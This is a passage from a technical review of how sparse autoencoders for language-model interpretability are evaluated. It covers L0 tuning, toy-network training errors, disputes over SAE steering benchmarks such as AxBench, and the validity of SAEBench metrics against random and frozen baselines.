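As an original example, suppose feature 1 fires on 30% of inputs and feature 2 fires independently on a third of inputs. Both fire on 10% of inputs, and feature 1 fires alone on 20%. The best angle is 22.5 degrees, which lowers the error from 0.100 to 0.059. Co-occurrence is therefore enough to cause mixing in this simplified SAE, even when the features are uncorrelated. In the five-feature experiment, uncorrelated features caused no mixing. That SAE had constant offsets, which can absorb a feature's average contribution, and its L0 was only slightly too low. Either difference may explain why the results differ.

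A larger experiment used 50 randomly correlated features in 100 dimensions, with a true L0 of 11. An SAE with that L0 learned every feature. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features together but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features. The researchers also built an SAE by hand from the true directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by how well they reconstruct activations at the same sparsity, which would lead them to reject the correct dictionary here.

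Starting training with a low L0 and raising it later does not fully correct the SAE's features. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training still had many wrong features at the end, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct ones.

The features in these experiments were perpendicular, so there was no superposition. In a version of the five-feature test with slightly overlapping directions, the latents mixed in feature 0 in the same way, but with more noise. The researchers used an L0 of 1.9 for this version because 1.8 distorted the SAE too much.

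A wrong L0 can't fully explain why the three designs failed in Korznikov and colleagues' constant setting, because the target L0 there matched the data and TopK succeeded with the same target.

### Finding the right L0 without an answer key

If reconstruction favours the wrong dictionary, a user needs some other guide. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions:

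$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|,$$

where $h$ is the number of latents and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. When many latents contain a bit of the same features, they point in more similar directions, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ should rise as the L0 moves away from the correct value. In the 50-feature experiment it was lowest at the true L0 of 11. With the same features squeezed into 40 dimensions, so that they overlapped, the minimum was still roughly there.

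The right L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. With 25 latents for the 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most frequent features that are active at once. Even at that L0, hedging made the SAE's latents impure.

The researchers then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b at a range of L0 values. Nobody knows the true L0 of these models, so the researchers compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a classifier can predict a label from a handful of latents. On both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once the L0 fell below about 200, and probing worked best at about the same point. Many published SAEs, including some for large models, have an L0 below 100.

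The two measures work very differently, so their agreement is good evidence that a very low L0 harms SAEs on real models. The evidence for a precise optimum is weaker. In the toy experiments, the correct L0 was at the minimum of the curve. For layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, the minimum lies in a long, shallow stretch, and the researchers took the best value from the bend before the sharp rise. They acknowledge that $c_{\text{dec}}$ is better at ruling out clearly wrong values than at finding the best one, and they recommend using it alongside other tests.

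An SAE may have no single best L0. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, some latents seemed purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect the L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others. BatchTopK applies one threshold to all latents after training, whereas JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each. JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on the probing tasks at high L0. In the toy model, a wide range of sparsity weights also led JumpReLU to an L0 near 11.

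A researcher who chose too low an L0 from a plot of sparsity against reconstruction was following normal practice, so a failure at that L0 counts against SAEs tuned that way. It became more reasonable to blame such a failure on set-up once users could detect a low L0 without ground truth. But if no single L0 suits all the latents in a BatchTopK SAE, better tuning can only partly help, and the remaining errors are a limitation of the design.

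### A toy network that had not finished training

When a testbed is itself a trained network, the experimenter has to train it properly too. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) describes a case where this went wrong. It is a small preprint by one independent researcher, and the error concerns a single tiny network, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Bal was reproducing earlier work on when networks use superposition. Each network compressed its input features $x$ into 20 hidden dimensions with a matrix $W$ and tried to rebuild them as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$. Each feature was zero with a probability called the sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Bal scored how far each feature had a dimension to itself:

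$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $W_i$ is the hidden direction of feature $i$. A feature with a dimension of its own scores 1, and two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension score 0.5 each. Bal classed features above 0.9 as dedicated and those between 0.1 and 0.9 as superposed.

Some networks in the sweep had 20 features and 20 dimensions. In these networks, about 8% of the features came out as superposed at a sparsity of 0.95, and about 82% at 0.99. A fully trained network should have had none. With 20 perpendicular directions of length 1, $W^\top W$ is the identity matrix, so the network can return every input exactly with $b = 0$, and sharing dimensions could only add error.

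The networks trained for 1,500 steps, which was enough at low sparsity. At a sparsity of 0.99, however, each feature is present in only 1% of samples, so the network rarely receives a signal about where to put it. An estimate made for this report shows why an unfinished network looks superposed. If the 20 directions are random and have length 1, the squared overlap between two of them averages 1/20. The denominator of $D_i$ is then about $1 + 19/20$, which gives a score of about 0.51. Features whose directions are still random therefore score almost the same as a pair that has settled into sharing a dimension.

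Bal noticed the problem because the result was impossible, and reran the suspicious settings for 8,000 steps. Every feature then became dedicated and the loss fell to about zero. Running each setting with three random seeds had not exposed the problem, because all three runs stopped too early. The networks with as many features as dimensions served as a negative control. In networks with more features than dimensions, the same mistake could easily have gone unnoticed, because researchers expect superposition there.

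This was a set-up error, because a researcher can find it without knowing the right answer, by training longer and checking whether the result changes. The same check applies to an SAE that has failed to learn rare features.

### AxBench and its score for SAEs

The largest dispute about whether SAEs got a fair test concerns steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations as it generates text. To steer with an SAE, a researcher picks a latent that seems to represent a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and adds its decoder direction to the activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared this with other ways of getting a model to mention a concept.

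AxBench used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two layers in each, and published SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection. For each layer, it drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts short model-written descriptions of what SAE latents respond to. SAE steering used the latent that each description belonged to. The supervised methods instead learned from 144 example texts per concept, half of which contained the concept.

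OpenAI's language model GPT-4o mini gave each steered response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, relating to the instruction, and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Steering too weakly has no effect and steering too strongly ruins the text, so for every method and concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five instructions, kept the best, and scored it on five others.

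The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection is the AUC for deciding whether a text contains the concept, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: ask the model to include the concept | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA: fine-tune a small set of added weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1: learn one direction for detection and steering | 0.543 | 0.938 |
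| DiffMean: subtract average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent that best separates the example texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Wu and colleagues tuned each method separately and tried other ways of steering with SAEs. Fixing the latent at a chosen value, as researchers at Anthropic had done, scored worse on average than adding its direction (0.088 against 0.165). Calculating the steering strength from a different estimate of the latent's maximum activation made little difference. But the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had the disadvantage of having been trained on the version of the model without instruction tuning.

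Taking the concepts from SAE descriptions also put the SAEs at a disadvantage, even though it gave each concept a latent that supposedly represents it. If a description is wrong, the SAE steers towards something else and scores badly, whereas the supervised methods are unaffected because they learn from texts written to fit the description. Wu and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that the descriptions often pick out individual words and miss more abstract concepts, and that this partly explains the SAEs' poor results.

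The last row of the table complicates that explanation. Using the example texts to choose a latent improved detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. A latent that reliably responds to a concept may not make the model write about it.

### Filtering out latents that do not steer

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) reply by distinguishing latents that mainly detect patterns in the input from latents that mainly influence the output. To find the second kind, they multiply a latent's decoder direction by the model's output weights, which gives the 20 words or word pieces that the latent should promote. The latent's output score is how much more likely the best-ranked of those 20 becomes when they turn the latent up strongly on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,").

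They applied the test to the pairs of concept and latent that Wu and colleagues used for Gemma-2-9B and dropped the pairs with low output scores. They did not train any new SAEs.

| Method, Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
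| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as Wu and colleagues reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that brings SAEs close to supervised methods. At layer 20, the filtered SAE reaches 87% of the performance of ReFT-r1, the best representation-based method. They report 90.7% for this comparison, but that figure is the SAE's ratio to LoRA.

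Much of the improvement appeared before Arad and colleagues filtered anything. Rerunning the test produced about three-quarters of the total gain at layer 31 and a little under a third at layer 20. They suggest that the cause was a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and took instructions from different datasets depending on whether the concept concerned text, mathematics or code.

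Arad and colleagues' averaging may also have raised their scores. They average each rating over five responses and then take the harmonic mean, while Wu and colleagues describe taking the harmonic mean for each response. Suppose one response rates 2 for the concept, 0 for fluency and 2 for the instruction, and another rates 0, 2 and 2. Under Wu and colleagues' method, each response scores zero. Under Arad and colleagues' method, the averages are 1, 1 and 2, and the overall score is 1.2. With the same ratings, averaging first can never give a lower result. The published averages don't show how much of the gain comes from the order of averaging, the judge or the instructions.

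The filter itself affects the scores, since the unfiltered rerun used the same judge and averaging. But each concept came with one latent, so dropping a latent also drops its concept. Arad and colleagues copied the other methods' scores from the original paper, where they cover all 500 concepts per layer. The remaining concepts might be easier for LoRA or ReFT-r1 too.

### Relabelling the latents

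Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also selected latents, but used topic tags instead of descriptions. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that fire on posts with a given tag and rarely on others. After discarding rare tags and latents with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best-matching latent-tag pairs. They steered Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32, again with published SAEs.

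On several forums the SAEs scored about as well as the LoRA result that Wu and colleagues reported. According to the full title of Jørgensen and Hansen's paper, SAEs can outperform simple baselines, and a score near LoRA's would be well above DiffMean's. But Jørgensen and Hansen call their work a partial rebuttal and say that SAE steering is still not fully competitive with prompting.

They also ran a control with 100 randomly chosen latents and the Neuronpedia descriptions, and the scores were largely consistent with those of Wu and colleagues. This suggests that most of the gain came from the new labels and the choice of latents rather than from some other change in the procedure. The control SAEs were less sparse than those in the main test, but sparsity made little difference in a separate comparison.

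Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a low L0 helps explain the disappointing results of SAE steering, because steering with a latent that mixes features pushes on several of them at once. But the SAEs that Jørgensen and Hansen steered successfully had an L0 of about 10, far below the value of about 200 that seemed best for Gemma-2-2b. The models differ, and choosing the 50 best matches could hide damage to the rest of the dictionary. Still, Jørgensen and Hansen's result makes it less likely that a low L0 is the main cause of the SAE scores in AxBench.

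Removing the output score from the selection lowered performance only modestly, so the score mattered less here than Arad and colleagues' results suggest. It is still unclear how best to choose latents. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), picking the latents whose activity correlates best with a behaviour gives suboptimal steering across several methods and tasks.

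### Whether the baselines got equal treatment

| | Wu and colleagues | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts tested | 500 descriptions per layer | Only those whose latent passes the filter | Tags from the 50 best matches |
| SAE training | Published SAEs | The same SAEs | Published SAEs, sparser versions |
| Strengths tried | 14 per concept | 14 per concept | 20 per pair |
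| Instructions | 5 for tuning, 5 for scoring | 5 for tuning, 5 for scoring | 20, with repeated cross-validation |
| Judge | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini |
| Other methods | All run on the same concepts | Copied from the original | Prompting rerun, the rest copied |

Jørgensen and Hansen present choosing a separate strength for each latent as an improvement, because they understood the original test to have used one strength for all features. Wu and colleagues say they chose the best strength for every concept, so this is probably not a real difference. Jørgensen and Hansen did, however, use more instructions for tuning.

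Only prompting received the new tags, and its scores rose as well, possibly because the model understands simple tags more easily. LoRA might have improved for the same reason, but its figure in the comparison comes from the old descriptions and different layers. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned their selection procedure by hand on layer 32 and seven of the forums. They held out layer 17 and the other four forums, which guards against overfitting but does not give the baselines equal tuning.

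Both replies also changed the task. Wu and colleagues gave each method a concept and measured how well it could steer towards it, whereas the replies measured how well SAEs steer towards concepts for which they have a suitable latent. This is a fair test of whether some latents correspond to concepts the model uses in its output, and there is good evidence that some do. It is less relevant to someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept, since the SAE may have no latent for it. The original scores are still a valid measurement of SAEs with automatic descriptions, which is how researchers commonly used them, but they underestimate the best latents in the same SAEs.

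A fairer comparison would run LoRA, ReFT-r1 and DiffMean on the concepts that remain after each selection, with the same judge, averaging and tuning budget. It would also report how many of the requested concepts each method could be applied to, and count those missing from the SAE as failures.

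## Whether the metric measures the property claimed

Even a sound method, run well on a good testbed with the right answer key, can give a misleading result if the score measures something other than the property claimed. Psychologists met this problem early, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed judging tests of such attributes by their construct validity, the extent to which the scores reflect the attribute they are supposed to reflect. Researchers can't compare the scores with the attribute itself, so they work out from theory how the scores should behave and check whether they do. Cronbach and Meehl recognised that a failed check is ambiguous, because the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment.

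The quality of an SAE trained on a language model can't be observed directly. A score for it needs to be valid, meaning that it measures that quality. It also needs to be reliable, meaning that it comes out the same when researchers repeat the measurement, and to have discriminating power, meaning that it differs between two SAEs by more than its own noise. Reliability and discriminating power are easier to check than validity, but they don't imply it. For example, the sum of the first column of an SAE's weights is perfectly repeatable and differs from one SAE to the next, but it has nothing to do with whether the SAE found real features.

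### Six scores for SAE quality

Chanin audited SAEBench, the collection of tests that most researchers use to compare SAEs on language models. He checked six of its metrics for reliability and discriminating power, and tested the validity of three of them against known features.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well a simple classifier can predict a label, such as "this text is in French", from a few latents |
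| sae-probes | The same, with 113 datasets instead of 5 |
| Autointerp | How well a language model can predict when a latent fires from a description that another model wrote |
| RAVEL | Whether changing some latents alters one fact about an entity and leaves other facts alone |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents removes a bias from a classifier |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting a few latents damages one classifier and spares related ones |

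SCR starts with a deliberately bad classifier. Suppose researchers train it to recognise texts about doctors, using data in which all the doctors are men and everyone else is a woman. The classifier can succeed by detecting gender, so it makes mistakes on balanced data. The researchers find the $N$ latents whose average activation differs most between texts about men and texts about women, and set them to zero. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that this recovers:

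$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

$A_{\text{biased}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, $A_{\text{after}}$ is its accuracy after the latents are removed, and $A_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the score is 0.5.

TPP uses four related classes, such as four professions, with a classifier for each. The researchers pick one class and delete the $N$ latents that matter most to its classifier. The score is the drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the average drop in the other three. If the chosen classifier loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 5 on average, the score is 0.15. The usual $N$ for both metrics is 10, though SAEBench reports results for $N$ from 2 to 500.

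### Noise, training and small differences

For the first check, Chanin ran every metric five times on the same published SAE for Gemma-2-2b, with a new random seed each time. Since the SAE did not change, any variation in the scores was noise. He then calculated that the scores of two SAEs, each run once, must be about 3.93 standard deviations apart before a researcher can be 95% confident that the SAEs differ. This threshold allows for noise in both scores and for the small number of repeats.

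The threshold was 0.008 for sae-probes with five latents and 0.016 for autointerp. For SCR it was 0.031 with 10 latents deleted and 0.086 with 500. TPP with 10 latents had an average score of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.010, so its threshold is about 0.04. Two SAEs would have to differ by more than the average score to exceed it. Three other SAEs, on Gemma, GPT-2 and Llama models, gave a similar pattern.

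For the second check, Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens of activations each and scored them repeatedly during training. The probing, autointerp and main RAVEL scores rose. TPP scores with 50 or more latents deleted fell for all four SAEs, and SCR scores at the usual setting fell for two.

He takes the decline at 500 latents to imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The data don't support this, because he left out the untrained checkpoint and fitted the trends only to results after the first 100 million tokens. In a separate test at the usual setting, an SAE with random weights scored about zero on SCR, compared with 0.208 for a trained one. However, more training doesn't always improve an SAE, because one whose L0 is too low can move away from the correct features as it trains. The falling scores are a reason for suspicion, but only a comparison with known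 features can show whether the metric or the SAE is getting worse.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2b, the share of latents that closely matched a latent in the larger run rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. TPP and sparse probing scores hardly changed over the same range, and SCR went up and down without a trend. Matching another SAE doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the true features, since both can make the same mistake. But scores that barely respond to such a large change in an SAE's latents are weak evidence about which features it has learned.

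Chanin also tested whether the metrics can detect small differences. He trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. The choice of version clearly accounted for variation beyond chance in only seven of 34 scores. Four of these were basic measures such as reconstruction error and the fraction of latents that ever fire, two were sae-probes scores, and one was a RAVEL score. The test had no positive control. The four versions may have been about equally good, in which case a sound metric would find no difference between them.

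Reconstruction error distinguished SAEs of different designs better than any other score in Chanin's comparison. Its differences between designs were about 14 times its noise, compared with 5 to 7 times for sae-probes and less than 2 for autointerp. Yet in the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, three SAE designs reconstructed their inputs reasonably well while recovering almost none of the features. A score can therefore do very well on both of the easier properties and still measure feature recovery poorly.

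### A perfect SAE with a mediocre score

The third check used known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs (five designs at seven L0 values each) on the synthetic benchmark with 16,384 features, and built artificial versions of the probing, SCR and TPP tasks. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active. He then compared each metric's ranking of the SAEs with their ranking by MCC, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other.

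The negative controls in the table are tasks about features that the SAEs had too few latents (4,096) to represent. A metric's scores on these tasks shouldn't correlate with an SAE's quality.

| Metric and tasks | Few latents (1 for probing, 10 for the others) | More (4 or 100) | Most (16 or 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
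| Sparse probing, negative control | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, negative control | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best, but its scores saturated. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Its negative control also depended on the data. When Chanin made all features fire 1.5 times as often, the correlation on features outside the dictionary rose to +0.73, probably because the classifier could guess them from related features that the SAE represented. TPP agreed with MCC more closely on the negative control than on the real tasks, so it can't mainly be measuring how well an SAE separates the features in its dictionary.

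At the usual setting of 10 latents, Chanin's positive control, a hand-written SAE with the true directions and activations, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Missing features can't explain this, because every SCR task used features in the hand-written dictionary. SCR's respectable correlation of +0.65 at this setting did not reveal the fault because it covered only trained SAEs, none of which came close to an MCC of 1.

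One possible explanation is that SCR always deletes a fixed number $N$ of latents. The perfect SAE represents a feature such as "male" with a single latent, so deleting 10 also removes nine latents that represent something else. A worse SAE that spreads the same feature over 10 latents loses only relevant ones. With 500 deletions, nearly all the latents removed from the perfect SAE would be irrelevant, which fits the drop from +0.65 to −0.64. Testing this would require choosing $N$ for each SAE according to how many latents represent the feature.

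SCR was also unstable across datasets. On variants of the benchmark with different firing rates or strengths, its correlation with MCC at the usual setting ranged from −0.10 to +0.90. Each correlation comes from five trained SAEs and one set of tasks, so the exact values mean little, but a useful metric should not depend so heavily on unknown properties of a language model.

Chanin could not test autointerp or RAVEL in this way, because autointerp needs latents that respond to text and RAVEL needs a language model whose answers can change. Both did fairly well on noise, and he includes autointerp and the main RAVEL score among the metrics worth reporting. But the evidence that these two are valid has to come from other controls.

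### Shuffling the decoder

Chanin tested two damaged SAEs on all six metrics, using Gemma-2-2b. In one, he shuffled the decoder directions, so that each latent fired at the right time but contributed another latent's direction. In the other, he randomised the weights and adjusted the threshold to keep the original L0.

| SAE | Sparse probing | sae-probes | Autointerp | SCR | TPP | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
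| Trained | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.046 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | −0.002 | 0.004 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.291 |

Shuffling did not change the two probing metrics or autointerp, because they use only the latents' activations, not the decoder. They can validly measure when latents fire, but they cannot support a claim about decoder directions. Steering a model with the shuffled SAE would push it towards the wrong concepts. SCR and TPP, the two metrics that Chanin recommends abandoning, easily detected the damage.

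An SAE with random weights reached a probing accuracy of 0.74, far above the 0.50 expected from guessing on balanced yes-or-no labels. A score of 0.74 can therefore look like modest success even when the SAE has learned nothing.

### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) as negative controls, keeping part of each at or near its random starting values. In the frozen-decoder SAE, they fixed the decoder directions and trained only the encoder. In the frozen-encoder SAE, they fixed the encoder weights and trained the thresholds and the decoder. In the soft-frozen SAE, they let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. If the usual metrics show that an SAE has learned meaningful features, a fully trained SAE should score well above all three controls.

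They trained these SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3-8B. The table gives the BatchTopK results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. Probing used one latent per concept, and causal editing was measured with the RAVEL test. For example, they replaced some of the latent values for Paris with those for Tokyo, then checked whether the model's answer about the country changed while its answer about the language stayed the same.

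| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On the fourth metric, autointerp, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90. About 30% of the frozen-encoder latents scored above 0.7, compared with the 0.5 expected from guessing.

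Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every metric. Their summary takes the best baseline for each metric, so the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the causal-editing figure from the soft-frozen one. The frozen decoder in the table is also only partly random, because its directions come from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's real activations. This raised its explained variance from 0.430 to 0.570.

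Their significance tests also weaken the claim. Across the layers and models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. They describe the gap as not significant in roughly a quarter of the probing and editing comparisons, but the counts give 19 of 60, or nearly a third. With three seeds per SAE, a gap that isn't significant may still be real. In most cases the gaps exist, but they are often small, which is a fair criticism of the metrics.

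An accidental result on Llama-3-8B shows how little range a metric can have. A frozen-decoder JumpReLU SAE failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Since a failed SAE scored this close to a trained one, the other baselines' similarly close scores mean very little.

### How random the soft-frozen baseline is

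The soft-frozen SAE is the strongest of the three baselines, and the argument that good scores don't require learned features leans heavily on it. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. If $d_0$ is the starting direction, the new one can be

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $d_0$. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular feature, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore choose $u$ to lie along the feature and raise the similarity from 0.02 to about 0.6.

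Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying close to any of the 73,728 directions is below $10^{-315}$. The calculation is sound for exact matches, and no latent is likely to pass the 0.8 threshold they use for recovery. But a latent can still align substantially with a feature without matching it. The encoder is also fully trainable, so the baseline hardly restricts when latents fire, which is all that probing and autointerp measure.

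They repeated the experiment with tighter limits. The second column below, calculated for this report, gives the highest similarity a latent can reach with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction. The starting directions were uniformly random in every row, so the last row differs from the frozen decoder in the previous table.

| Minimum similarity to start | Highest similarity to a new feature | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
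|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

A cosine-similarity limit of 0.95 lets a decoder direction turn by only 18 degrees, but that was enough to close about 60% of the gap in explained variance between the fully frozen and fully trained SAEs, and about three-quarters of the gap in causal editing. The soft-frozen SAE is therefore better described as restricted than random. Its scores show that reconstruction and causal editing don't require directions close to the true features. The fully frozen decoder did much worse on both metrics, so this doesn't mean that random directions do well on them.

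On sparse probing, by contrast, the SAE with fully frozen decoder directions scored 0.669, against 0.721 for the fully trained one, and letting the directions move a little did not raise the score. Most of the score above the 0.5 expected from guessing therefore came without any learned decoder directions. This is the best evidence in the experiment that a metric responds largely to something other than those directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, a few will correlate with any concept by chance.

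They chose the limit of 0.8 because ordinary SAEs seem to behave similarly early in training. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its directions were still close to where they started. The resemblance may mean that ordinary SAEs learn little beyond small adjustments, or that the baseline is roughly an SAE stopped early. Training both kinds on synthetic activations with as many dimensions as a real model's would help decide between these explanations, because researchers could measure how close each one's directions come to the true features.

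### SAEs trained on untrained networks

Another negative control randomises the network being explained rather than the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same scale. Some versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens, and others randomised those too. As a further control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so that no token had a consistent representation.

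A language model scored each latent by writing a description of it and then judging whether marks on a set of texts correctly showed where the latent had fired. In the larger models, trained and random networks had very similar scores, while the control with inconsistent tokens scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, which agrees with an earlier study that found a clear difference in one-layer networks.

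SAEs can still find real features in a random network. The network gives the word "the" much the same starting vector each time, so a latent that fires on "the" is a correct and easily described finding. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse and that random networks preserve this structure or even strengthen it. Their measure of how many different tokens activate a latent supports this. In random networks, latents tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas in trained models they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

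Autointerp is a reasonable measure of whether a person could describe a latent, but a poor measure of whether the latent reflects something the network learned. A random network is a negative control only for claims about what the network learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same test to interpretability methods more generally. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that apparently responded to the people's emotions. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. In the 2025 paper's example, a randomly initialised BERT language model processes 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of its activations correlate with whether the review is positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicts this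 better than chance.

Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, but the classifier might still succeed, because activations in a random network still carry information about which words are in the sentence. The error is treating the classifier's accuracy as evidence that the network computes sentiment. The paper classes this as a mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed, separate from noise and from cases where several explanations fit equally well. It recommends testing whether a method's result on the trained network exceeds its results on randomised versions. For classifiers, this test eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

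Replacing all of a network's weights with random ones tests whether training was necessary for a result, while randomising one block tests whether that block's trained weights were. Partly trained versions can show when the result first appeared. None of these comparisons shows whether a correct explanation would score highly.

### When the ground-truth scores disagree

Even when the true features are known, researchers must choose which score to use. Besides MCC, Chanin calculated a ground-truth F1 score, which measures how accurately each latent detects the true feature whose activity it follows most closely. It combines precision (the share of the latent's firings that coincide with the feature) and recall (the share of the feature's occurrences during which the latent fires).

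F1 and MCC favoured different L0 values on the same 35 SAEs. For four of the five designs, F1 fell steadily as L0 rose from 15 to 45. For the fifth, Matryoshka, F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. MCC either rose gently with L0 or levelled off. A researcher tuning these SAEs by MCC would therefore often choose a larger L0 than one tuning by F1.

MCC does not depend on the latents' activity. Suppose a latent points exactly along a feature's direction and fires whenever the feature is present, but also fires equally often when it is absent. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67, but it still contributes 1 to the MCC. Raising the L0 makes such extra firings more common.

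F1 can also be high when MCC is low. If there are four perpendicular features and all four of an SAE's latents perfectly match feature 1, each latent has an F1 of 1, because several latents can be scored against the same feature. The MCC is only 0.25, because one-to-one matching leaves three features without a good latent.

Choosing MCC or F1 as the reference can reverse the conclusion about another metric. With 16 latents, sparse probing on single features correlated at +0.49 with MCC and −0.22 with F1. Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either one. That is reasonable when MCC and F1 measure different properties, but it gives each metric two chances to pass, and users still have to know which property matters for their task. Finding every text that mentions a concept requires accurate firing, while steering depends more on the direction.

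Reconstruction can disagree with both MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained Matching Pursuit SAEs, more overlap between the true directions improved reconstruction but lowered both scores, which suggests that the SAEs used the overlap to reduce their error.

### False failures and false passes

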